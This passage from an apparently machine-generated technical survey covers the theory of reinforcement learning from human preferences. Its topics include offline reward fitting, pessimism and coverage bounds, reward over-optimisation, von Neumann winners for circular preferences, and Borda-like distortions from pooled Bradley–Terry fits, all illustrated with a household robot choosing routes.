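| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | $e^{10/m}\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 210 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 10 | 2 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 7.4 |

Giving the learner one bit of feedback per episode instead of one per step multiplies its regret by 3,000, so it would need about nine million times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. Nearly all of the increase comes from passing a large total through a curve that is flat at both ends, where changes in the total barely change the output.

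These bits rate one segment at a time, so the result doesn't carry over directly to comparisons. In the problems behind the lower bound, every segment earns close to the maximum, and a rater calls almost all of them "good". If the rater compared two such segments, the high reward they share would cancel, leaving a difference of at most ½, where the logistic curve is nearly at its steepest. The exponential number of ratings needed is therefore an argument for comparisons, at least where most behaviour is similarly good. When the two segments differ greatly in reward, comparisons have the same exponential problem.

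Shorter clips limit how large that difference can be, which is a reason to show them to people. Liu, Wang and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each episode, and equal lengths are best under their analysis. But their model assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, which the subjects of the delivery study did not do. The shorter the clip, the more of its value lies in what happens afterwards.

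## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The learners described so far run new trajectories and ask new questions when they are uncertain. When this is impractical, the learner has to find a good policy using only one batch of comparisons that people answered beforehand. Researchers call this *offline* learning.

Developers usually fit a reward model to the stored answers, then train a policy to maximise the fitted reward. The fitted reward tends to be accurate for behaviour that is common in the dataset. But policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest fitted reward, and that behaviour may be rare in the dataset.

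### Fitting the reward

Let $\tau_i^+$ be the trajectory that the person preferred in comparison $i$, and $\tau_i^-$ the other one. With linear utility and a logistic link, the *maximum-likelihood* estimate $\hat{\mathbf w}$ of the weights minimises

$$\ell(\mathbf w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\bigl(\langle \mathbf w,\ \phi(\tau_i^+)-\phi(\tau_i^-)\rangle\bigr).$$

This is the loss from the delivery study, summed over the answers instead of averaged.

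Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this estimate converges in the following sense. If the stored comparisons vary in every relevant direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle\hat{\mathbf w}-\mathbf w^*,\mathbf x_i\rangle^2}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

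where $\mathbf x_i$ is the difference between the two feature lists, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ plays the role of the slope bound. The left side is the typical error in the estimated utility difference *over the stored pairs*. The theorem puts no such limit on the error for other pairs.

Developers of language models often ask people to rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on such rankings, OpenAI split each ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and used the loss above. Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting estimate also converges, although the pairs from one ranking are not independent. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives a more accurate estimate when the dataset is large.

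A model with nearly minimal loss can still fail to rank responses correctly, even on the training data. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) considers two near-synonymous responses whose scores can differ by at most a tiny amount, such as 0.01, under any available model. People always prefer one of them. A model that gives both the same score fails to rank them, yet its loss is 0.693, only slightly above the best available model's 0.688. In the Bradley–Terry model with a realizable utility, however, people would be almost indifferent between such responses, and choosing the wrong one would reduce utility by at most 0.01, much less than rare behaviour can.

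### An overrated shortcut

Suppose the robot can take three routes. The edge has utility 1, the rug 0, and a shortcut behind the sofa −1. The designer fixes the estimate for the rug at 0 and limits the other two to between −5 and 5. The dataset contains 999 comparisons of the edge with the rug and one comparison of the sofa route with the rug.

Under the logistic link, the person mistakenly prefers the sofa route in that one comparison with probability 0.27. If this happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the sofa route's utility is 5, the highest value the designer allows, and the edge's estimate is close to 1. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore always drives behind the sofa and loses 2 per episode compared with the edge.

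The fitted reward still looks accurate on the dataset. Its error of 6 affects only one pair in 1,000, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.19. If the dataset had a million comparisons but still only one about the sofa, this error would be 0.006, but the robot would drive behind the sofa just as often. The robot's expected loss is at least 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 in both cases. More data would help only if it included more sofa routes.

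Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a problem with four actions. The greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons the dataset contains. On the same problem, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Choosing the option with the highest fitted reward is more likely to go wrong when there are many rare options. With ten routes like the one behind the sofa, each compared once with the rug, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one wins its comparison by mistake, and one such mistake is enough to mislead the policy.

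### Pessimism step by step

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues changes how the learner uses the estimate:

1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep all weights close enough to the estimate to remain plausible. The convergence theorem determines how close.
3. For each policy, find the lowest value that any plausible weights give it, relative to a reference.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

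For linear utilities, the lowest value has a simple form:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\langle\hat{\mathbf w},\ \phi(\pi)-\mathbf v\rangle-f\,\bigl\|\phi(\pi)-\mathbf v\bigr\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $\phi(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected features, $\mathbf v$ is the reference, $f$ is the permitted distance from the estimate, and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\mathbf x_i\mathbf x_i^\top$ over the dataset. If the data don't cover some direction, adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ keeps the formula defined. The second term penalises uncertainty and is large for behaviour unlike the stored comparisons.

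In the example, 999 answers put the edge's utility between roughly 0.86 and 1.14. The single answer about the sofa route is compatible with a utility anywhere from about −2.9 to 5. The lowest values are therefore 0.86 for the edge, 0 for the rug and −2.9 for the sofa route, so the robot takes the edge.

When all episodes are equally long, comparisons cannot determine the weight on "number of steps", because it adds the same amount to every trajectory's reward. This ambiguity is harmless, since it does not affect which policy is better, but it would make the value of every policy look extremely uncertain. Subtracting the features of a typical stored trajectory from those of each policy removes it.

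The proof starts from the fact that, with high probability, the true weights are among the plausible ones. The chosen policy's true value is then at least its lowest value under any plausible weights. That lowest value is at least as high as the optimal policy's, because the learner chose the policy whose lowest value is highest. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the optimal policy's true value and its lowest value. This gap is small if the data determine the value of the *optimal* policy well, even if they say little about the sofa route.

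An optimistic learner would instead try the sofa route, but a fixed dataset provides no new answers to correct the mistake. A pessimistic learner can also choose wrongly, because the robot would still take the edge even if the sofa route were the best. A guarantee must therefore assume that the dataset covers good behaviour.

### Two measures of coverage

Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of trajectories under a target policy $\pi$, and $\mu$ the distribution in the dataset. Coverage by trajectory and coverage by state-action pair are

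$$C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $h$ is the time step. Smaller numbers mean better coverage. Suppose the target policy always makes the right move, and the policy that gathered the data made it half the time, independently at each of 20 steps. If the robot's state doesn't depend on its moves, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 2. But only one stored trajectory in $2^{20}$ makes all 20 right moves, so $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is about a million.

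Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general reward functions, including those that depend on the whole trajectory. Their algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of trajectories. When that reference is the dataset itself, the number of comparisons needed is at most of order

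$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{traj}}\,\kappa^2\,\log|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the inverse of the slope bound and $\log|\mathcal R|$ measures the size of the set of reward functions. If trajectories share a few features, a much smaller number can replace $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, because an answer about one trajectory is also informative about others. With high probability, the returned policy is also at least as good as the behaviour that serves as the reference, even if the data cover the optimal policy badly.

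The maximisation over policies is hard to compute in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another pessimistic algorithm, whose bound on the number of labelled comparisons matches that of Zhan and colleagues.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that good coverage of state-action pairs isn't always enough, even when the utility is a sum of single-step rewards. In a version of their example, a robot crosses two rooms and turns left or right in each. The dataset contains only two distinct trajectories, in equal numbers.

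| Turns | Share of dataset | Return if left turns earn 1 | Return if right turns earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each turn occurs half the time in each room, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 2. But both stored trajectories have a return of 1 under either reward, so people are equally likely to prefer either one. The learner cannot tell from any amount of such data whether the robot should turn left or right, and any policy loses at least 1 under one of the two rewards. If the learner saw the reward of each turn, it could tell from a single trajectory.

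A second lower bound shows that even when coverage by trajectory is finite, the worst-case loss is at least of order $\sqrt{(C_{\mathrm{traj}}-1)/N}$ when the number $N$ of comparisons is large. The upper bound's dependence on $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ and $N$ is therefore nearly optimal.

### When state-action coverage is enough

*Adversarial Policy Optimization* takes these lower bounds to mean that coverage by trajectory is essential for offline learning from preferences. This is too broad. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee that uses only $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ of the optimal policy. It holds under these conditions:

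- The utility is the sum of rewards for single steps, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known temperature.
- Both trajectories in each pair come independently from the same Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state and time step alone.
- The true reward function is in the set that the learner searches.
- The learner's set of value functions can represent the value of every policy considered. It must also be *complete*, meaning that it still contains the result after the learner adds any candidate reward to the expected value of the next state.

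The algorithm fits rewards and values together and evaluates policies pessimistically. With exact value functions and enough rounds of optimisation, its loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}/n}$, times constants that depend on the link function.

The two-room dataset violates the second condition. The robot always turns right after turning left, and left after turning right. If its state includes only the room, no Markov policy behaves like this. A Markov policy that turned left half the time in each room would produce all four trajectories, and comparing "left, left" with "right, right" would reveal the reward. Adding the previous turn to the state would make the robot's policy Markov, but the dataset would then contain no left turn in the state "turned left before", so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ would be infinite. The results of Zhan and colleagues and of Ren and Xie are therefore consistent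 with each other.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, explain the role of the Markov property. A fitted reward can be too high at one step and too low at another, so that the errors cancel in every stored trajectory but not under the new policy. In the two-room dataset, an error of +1 for a left turn in the first room can cancel an error of −1 for a right turn in the second. With a Markov policy, what happens after a state is independent of how the robot got there, so the same left turn also occurs before a left turn in the second room. The total error then varies between trajectories unless the separate errors are harmless constants.

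This argument bounds how much the errors can grow when the policy changes. In the improved version that Ren and Xie use, the square of the average error in return under the new policy is at most $H\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times the mean squared error on the stored trajectories. With 20 steps and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=2$, this factor is 40, while the simpler argument based on $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ gives a factor of about a million.

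Jia and colleagues also give a guarantee for the two-stage practice without pessimism, but it requires the data to cover *every* policy that the second stage might return. In the robot example, only one of the 2,000 stored trajectories takes the sofa route, so its coverage coefficient is 2,000, compared with about 2 for the edge. With pessimism, only the coefficient for the edge has to be small.

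The better result often doesn't help with language models. If each word is an action and the state contains all the text so far, the last state includes nearly the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage by state-action pair is then essentially the same as coverage by trajectory.

Ren and Xie treat the temperature and the episode length as fixed, but these can make the bound on the number of comparisons very large. If returns range from 0 to 20 and the temperature is 1, their constant $1/\alpha_{\mathrm C}$ is about a billion, and the bound grows in proportion to it. As before, the constant is large because the link function is nearly flat when two returns are far apart. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot reduce it by choosing pairs with closer returns.

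The assumption that utility adds up across steps is just as important. Ren and Xie study tasks that succeed only if every step is right, such as writing a proof. If the data contain the right move half the time at each step, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is only 2, but only about one in a million 20-step episodes succeeds. They prove that a learner that sees only success or failure may need a number of trajectories proportional to $2^H$. Comparisons would not help, because two failures have the same utility.

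When people compare single actions, the data don't need to cover whole trajectories. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons in which a person judges two actions in the same state by their optimal future value. The data then need to cover the states that the optimal policy visits and the actions available there. The link function also only has to handle differences in value between single actions, which can be much smaller than differences between returns. But the person must be able to judge what optimal behaviour would achieve after each action, as in the regret preference model.

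### Low error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model has an *error-regret mismatch* if its average error on the data distribution is low but optimising it produces a policy with high regret. Regret here is the final policy's loss relative to the best policy. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low worst-case regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a mismatch.

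Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each of the 100 state-action pairs in the robot's room makes up 1 per cent of the data. If the average error is 0.0001, no pair can have an error above 0.01. The estimated return of a 20-step episode is then wrong by at most 0.2, and the policy with the highest estimated return falls short of the best policy by at most 0.4. With a million pairs instead of 100, the average error would have to be 10,000 times smaller for the same guarantee.

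Suppose a bad policy uses only states and actions that together make up less than 1 per cent of the data. A reward model could give all of these pairs the maximum reward of 1 and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error would be below 0.01, yet the bad policy would have the highest possible fitted return. A low test error is therefore reassuring only if it is low compared with the share of the data that covers the rarest behaviour the policy could adopt. Unlike the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited comparisons, this problem would be solved by more data about the rare behaviour.

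### Staying close to the data

In language-model training, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also limits this damage. The original model, here called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often produced the data too. When transitions are deterministic, the policy that is best for the fitted utility $\hat u$ under this penalty is

$$\pi(\tau)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\hat u(\tau)/\beta}.$$

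A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a theoretical reason for such penalties, because the penalties keep the policy within the data's coverage.

In the robot's dataset, the edge makes up 49.95 per cent of the trajectories, the rug 50 per cent and the sofa route 0.05 per cent. The fitted utilities match the true ones for the edge (1) and the rug (0), but the sofa route has a fitted utility of 5 and a true utility of −1.

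| Penalty β | Share of sofa routes | Fitted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (policy unchanged) | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 3.86 | −0.48 |
| Zero (no penalty) | 100% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The fitted value rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then collapses. This pattern is called *over-optimisation*. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues that observed it in practice, where the true reward rose and then fell as training continued.

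A moderate penalty helps here because it limits how much the probability of rare behaviour can grow. At β = 1, no route's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. But the penalty doesn't correct the reward, and the designer cannot find the best β from the fitted values. The penalty also limits behaviour whose value is well established. At β = 1, the robot takes the edge only 70 per cent of the time, whereas the pessimistic policy always takes it and earns 1.

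The penalty works less well when there are many rare mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 comparisons each compare a different rare route, with utility −1, with the rug, and the other 900 compare the edge with the rug. About 27 rare routes will be preferred by mistake and get a fitted utility of 5. They make up 1.35 per cent of the dataset, but at β = 1 the penalised policy takes one of them in 54 per cent of episodes. This policy's true value is about −0.21, which is lower than that of the policy that gathered the data. For long texts or long robot episodes, nearly every trajectory is rare, so a reward model has to generalise well from shared features to avoid this problem.

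*Direct preference optimisation*, a common way to train language models, omits the separate reward model. It replaces the utility in the likelihood loss with $\beta\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))$ and fits the policy directly to the answers. The method still needs coverage, and the bound that Jia and colleagues prove for it depends on the worst-covered policy in the set it searches.

Collecting new answers during training can hide an inaccurate reward model, because people correct the errors that the current policy exploits. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues tested whether a learned reward still works when a new policy trains on it, starting from random behaviour. They found failures in experiments on small grid-like problems and simulated continuous control. A new policy can try behaviour that the first policy never tried, where nobody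 has corrected the reward. Good performance by the policy trained alongside a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to reuse.

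## When no single utility explains the preferences

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that one fixed utility explains the answers. But a person's preferences may be circular, the answers may come from people who want different things, or preferences may change while the robot learns. Guarantees exist for all these cases, though most are for something other than a high return.

### Preferences that run in a circle

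Suppose the robot's owner judges routes by speed, quietness and tidiness, and prefers whichever route is better in at least two of these respects. The rug route is the fastest, then the edge, then the sofa route. The edge is the quietest, then the sofa route, then the rug. The sofa route is the tidiest, then the rug, then the edge. The owner therefore prefers the rug to the edge, the edge to the sofa route, and the sofa route to the rug. No utility can produce this cycle. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive in this way.

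Wang and colleagues therefore also study a setting without a utility or a link function. They assume only that for every pair of trajectories there is a probability $M(\tau,\tau')$ that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$. There is then no return to maximise, so they define the goal through a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a trajectory, and the player whose trajectory the person prefers wins. A *von Neumann winner* is a policy $\pi^*$ that wins at least half the time against every opponent:

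$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi^*,\,\tau'\sim\pi}\,M(\tau,\tau')\ \ge\ \tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

Such a policy always exists if it may choose at random. For the owner's circular preferences, the solution is the same as in rock-paper-scissors. The robot takes each route with probability one third and wins exactly half the time against any single route.

The probabilities are less obvious when the preferences have different strengths. Suppose the owner prefers the rug to the edge in 90 per cent of comparisons, the edge to the sofa route in 70 per cent, and the sofa route to the rug in 60 per cent. The von Neumann winner has to tie with all three routes. This happens when the probability of each route is proportional to the margin between the *other two*:

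$$p_{\text{rug}}:p_{\text{edge}}:p_{\text{sofa}}=0.2:0.1:0.4 .$$

The robot takes the rug in 2/7 of episodes, the edge in 1/7 and the sofa route in 4/7. Against the rug, for example, this mixture wins with probability $\tfrac27(0.5)+\tfrac17(0.1)+\tfrac47(0.6)=0.5$. The robot takes the sofa route most often, even though that route wins an average of only 45 per cent of its comparisons with the other two and the rug wins 65 per cent.

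Winning half the time is a modest guarantee. In any one episode the robot takes a single route, and whenever it drives behind the sofa, the owner would have preferred the edge with probability 0.7. The guarantee only compares the available policies with each other, so it holds even if the owner dislikes all of them. It also ignores the strength of preferences. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if a utility exists and transitions are deterministic, but with random transitions it can be a poor one. In the earlier example of a risky policy that loses nine comparisons in ten, the von Neumann winner is the safe policy, whose expected return is a tenth of the risky policy's.

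The concept also has a separate justification in voting theory, where it is called *maximal lotteries*. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that it is the only rule with two consistency properties. First, if the rule selects the same lottery over options for two groups of people, it also selects that lottery for the combined group. Second, adding near-copies of one option does not change the probabilities the rule assigns to the others.

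### A game between two copies of the room

The robot has about a million billion policies, so we can't solve this game by listing them. Wang and colleagues turn it into a game played step by step. They take two copies of the room, with a different player steering the robot in each. Neither robot affects the other. At the end of the episode, a person compares the two trajectories.

Each player sees only its own copy. Otherwise, one player could watch the other's robot head for the rug and respond with the sofa route, which a robot alone in its room could not do. In an equilibrium of this restricted game, neither player can win more often by switching policies. Wang and colleagues prove that both players' equilibrium policies are von Neumann winners of the original problem.

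This game is much easier if people judge only the final state, for instance how clean a kitchen is when the robot has finished. Each player can then run a standard algorithm for *adversarial* decision processes, in which an opponent may choose a new reward function for every episode. The procedure is simple:

1. Both algorithms choose a policy and run it for one episode.
2. A person compares the two final states.
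3. The algorithm with the preferred state receives a reward of 1 at the last step, and the other receives 0.

To either algorithm, the other's changing behaviour looks like a changing reward for final states. Both algorithms have low regret, so no fixed policy would have done much better against the opponents they actually met. It follows that no policy can beat the average of an algorithm's past policies by much. With finitely many states, the number of episodes, each with one comparison, is of order

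$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε now means that no policy beats the result with a probability above $\tfrac12+\tfrac\varepsilon2$. The slope bound has disappeared, because the learner never converts probabilities into utilities. The number is still large. In the robot's room, with 25 squares, 4 moves, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it is two billion. For environments that are linear in $d$ features, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound of order $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$. With ten features this exceeds $10^{32}$ comparisons, so it establishes only that the number is polynomial.

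If people judge whole trajectories, the learner needs a set of candidate preference functions that contains the true one. Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm for games with hidden information. Their version keeps the candidates that fit the answers and looks for an equilibrium among them. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the complexity of the candidate set, so the preferences can't be entirely arbitrary. Even without slipping, the robot has $4^{20}$ possible sequences of moves, about a trillion. If the preference between any two of them could be anything, the learner could infer nothing about one pair from an answer about another.

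In 2022, Chen and colleagues had already given an algorithm for general preferences. It assumes that one policy beats all others. Wang and colleagues point out that this policy may be randomised, so the assumption always holds, even when preferences are circular, and the policy is a von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues' own method for final states is efficient to compute when there are finitely many states, unlike the 2022 algorithm. They leave open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find a von Neumann winner.

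Language-model researchers apply the same idea to single responses and call it *Nash learning from human feedback*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines its goal as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A model can approach this goal by *self-play*, in which it generates competing responses and learns from comparisons between them. Simple self-play can cycle, as when players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the last move. The average of all past versions may then converge while the current version never does, and averaging many versions of a large model is impractical. The paper mentions EGPO, a method that provably makes the current version converge. In each *extragradient* step, EGPO takes a trial step, computes the direction of improvement there, and then moves in that direction from the starting point.

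### Optimal policies without a reward

A von Neumann winner handles circular preferences by choosing at random. Without such circles, an ordinary optimal policy may exist even when no reward function can express the person's preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) identify when this happens in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They assume that a person ranks *gambles* over trajectories, such as a 99 per cent chance of docking and a 1 per cent chance of a collision. A policy is optimal if, from every situation that can arise, it leads to a gamble at least as good as any other policy's.

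A complete ranking without cycles does not guarantee that one policy is optimal at every step. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with essentially the following example. A robot can press a button or leave it alone at each of two steps, and a coin is flipped after the first step. At the start, the owner wants as few presses as possible. But if the robot leaves the button alone and the coin lands heads, the owner then wants as many as possible. The best plan from the start includes not pressing after heads, while the best plan after heads is to press, so no policy is optimal at both moments.

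The missing condition is *consistency*. If gamble B is at least as good as gamble A, then replacing A with B inside a larger gamble must never make the larger gamble worse. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking guarantees a deterministic optimal policy. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the robot takes the action that leads to the best gamble. At each earlier step, every action leads to a mixture of situations in which the robot already behaves optimally, and consistency ensures that improving the parts of a mixture doesn't make the mixture worse. The environment doesn't have to be Markov, because the policy may depend on the full history.

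Expected reward can express a ranking only if two further conditions hold, by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Convexity* requires both consistency and its converse, so if replacing A with B in a larger gamble doesn't make that gamble worse, B must be at least as good as A. *Interpolation* requires any outcome ranked between two others to be exactly as good as some gamble on those two.

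Reasonable preferences can violate these conditions and still have optimal policies. Suppose the owner wants as few collisions as possible and uses speed only to break ties. The owner then ranks a slow, safe run below a fast, safe run and above a collision. A gamble between the fast run and a collision is better than the slow run if the chance of a collision is zero, and worse if the chance is any higher. No such gamble is exactly as good as the slow run, so interpolation fails. In another of Colaço Carr and colleagues' examples, the person prefers good outcomes to bad ones when there is no chance of a disaster, but otherwise cares only how large that chance is. Adding a 1 per cent chance of disaster to both a good and a mediocre route makes the person indifferent between them, which violates convexity.

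These examples matter less in a single known environment. If the robot can choose among finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough penalty for collisions produces the behaviour that the tie-breaking rule requires. For example, if any two unequal collision probabilities differ by at least 0.001 and speed is worth at most 20 points, any penalty above 20,000 is enough. But the designer has to know these numbers, and the penalty may be too small for the next environment. The earlier cancer-treatment study needed a penalty of this kind, and used 60 for the patient's death. The theorem shows that an optimal policy exists without such a penalty, but not how to learn the ranking or how many comparisons that would take.

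### When some trajectories are incomparable

A complete ranking is itself a strong assumption, because the owner may be unable to say whether a fast, noisy run is better than a slow, quiet one. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) models a person who makes no errors and has no cyclic preferences, but who may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked.

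Several utilities together can represent these preferences. One trajectory is better than another if it scores at least as high on every utility and higher on at least one. If each trajectory scores higher on a different utility, the two are incomparable. For the owner, one utility for speed and one for quietness might be enough. Drago and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of utilities that represents the preferences is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their result does not cover planning with those utilities.

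The paper also gives a faster method that may use more utilities than necessary. Its running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories, but this bound is of limited help because that number can be very large. With 100 state-action pairs and 20 steps, there are up to $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ trajectories.

Utilities that fit the same ranking can favour different policies, as in the earlier problem of a safe outcome and a gamble. Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy *dominates* another only if it has the higher expected utility under every utility that fits. Neither of the two policies in the table dominates the other.

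| Policy | Best trajectory | Middle | Worst | Value with utilities 4, 2, 0 | Value with utilities 4, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bold | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

For a complete ranking, we can check dominance by adding up each policy's probabilities from the best trajectory downwards, without going through infinitely many utilities. One policy dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. Here the cautious policy's totals are 50, 100 and 100 per cent, and the bold policy's are 80, 80 and 100 per cent. Each is ahead at one point, so neither dominates.

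When some trajectories are incomparable, the same test has to succeed for every complete ranking that agrees with the person's partial one. Ten trajectories can have up to 3.6 million such rankings. Drago and colleagues know of no efficient test and conjecture that none exists. They call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it. Because they assume so little about the person's preferences, both policies in the table could be optimal.

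### Replacing a utility with rewards

Planning is easiest with rewards for single steps, so Drago and colleagues also ask how much a robot loses when such rewards only approximate the utility. Their method chooses the utilities and the rewards together to minimize the sum of squared errors over all trajectories, while keeping the person's ranking intact. If this minimum is $\eta^*$ and there are $m$ utilities, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{m\eta^*}$.

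An owner might mind if the robot drives on the rug at all, but not care how often. Over two steps, each on or off the rug, the owner's utility can be set to 1 if the robot stays off the rug in both and 0 otherwise.

| Steps on the rug | True utility | Best sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 |
| One (either step) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | −0.25 |

Each of the four trajectories has an error of 0.25, so $\eta^*=4\times0.25^2=0.25$ and the bound on the loss is 1. Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss can also be large. Suppose the robot has to choose between a route with exactly one step on the rug and a route with a 49 per cent chance of none and a 51 per cent chance of two. The fitted rewards give the first route 0.25 and the second 0.24, so the robot takes the first and is certain to annoy the owner, although the second has an expected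 utility of 0.49.

The bound gets looser as the number of trajectories grows, because it uses the sum of the errors rather than their average. If a million trajectories each have an error of 0.01, $\eta^*$ is 100 and the bound is 20, even though the loss cannot exceed 0.02.

### Several people behind one set of answers

Often a utility explains each person's preferences, but the learner pools many people's answers without recording who gave each one. Suppose three people share the robot. Each answers according to the Bradley–Terry model at temperature 1, and each pair of routes comes up equally often.

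| | Edge | Rug | Sofa route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for Ana | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for Ben | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for Carla | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2.67 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Average chance of winning a comparison | 70% | 67% | 13% |
| Score from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit | 1.97 | 1.85 | 0 |

The rug route has twice the average utility of the edge route, but the utility fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks the edge route first. Carla's strong preference for the rug route counts little more than Ben's mild preference for the edge route, because nobody can choose a route in more than 100 per cent of comparisons.

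This is an instance of a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When answers depend on something that the learner doesn't observe, a Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks options by their average chance of winning, also called the *Borda count*, and not by their average utility. To see why, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of answers that prefer option $i$ to option $j$, and $s_i$ the fitted score. The likelihood is highest when

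$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}\quad\text{for every option } i .$$

The right side is the option's Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side increases with the option's score, so ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

The hidden influence can be a circumstance rather than a person's identity. The same owner may want quiet when the baby is asleep and speed when it is awake. A learner that doesn't know whether the baby is asleep faces the same problem.

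A von Neumann winner would not help Carla, because the edge beats the rug in 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons and beats the sofa route in 82 per cent. If each comparison were labelled with the person who made it, the learner could instead fit a separate utility for each person and average them. Averaging would treat Carla's 12 and Ana's 4 as amounts on a common scale. But the learner infers both numbers from how rarely each person errs, so Carla's may be larger only because she is more attentive.

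Anonymous comparisons may not reveal that people disagree. If half the people rank the routes edge, rug, sofa and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everybody were indifferent. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers cannot identify the different types of people, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. In this example, rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the divided group would produce only two of the six possible orders.

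The pooled order also depends on which pairs people see. Suppose people compare the edge and the rug only with the sofa route. The edge then gets a score of 1.53 and the rug 2.45, so the rug comes first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube. A language model predicted the probabilities of 12 outcomes, and a truthful judge said which of two candidate outcomes was closer to the actual outcome, which was the hidden context. Most candidates came from the model's own predictions, so some pairs were much more common than others. In 107 of 153 conditions, the best Bradley–Terry fit even ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count.

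The training also damaged predictions that had been accurate. It moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the relevant condition, because an outcome can be close to what happens without ever happening itself. A learner that knew the judge's rule used the same comparisons without this shift. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, but it shows that the judge's answers contained the right information and that the error came from interpreting them under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

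### A budget for wrong answers

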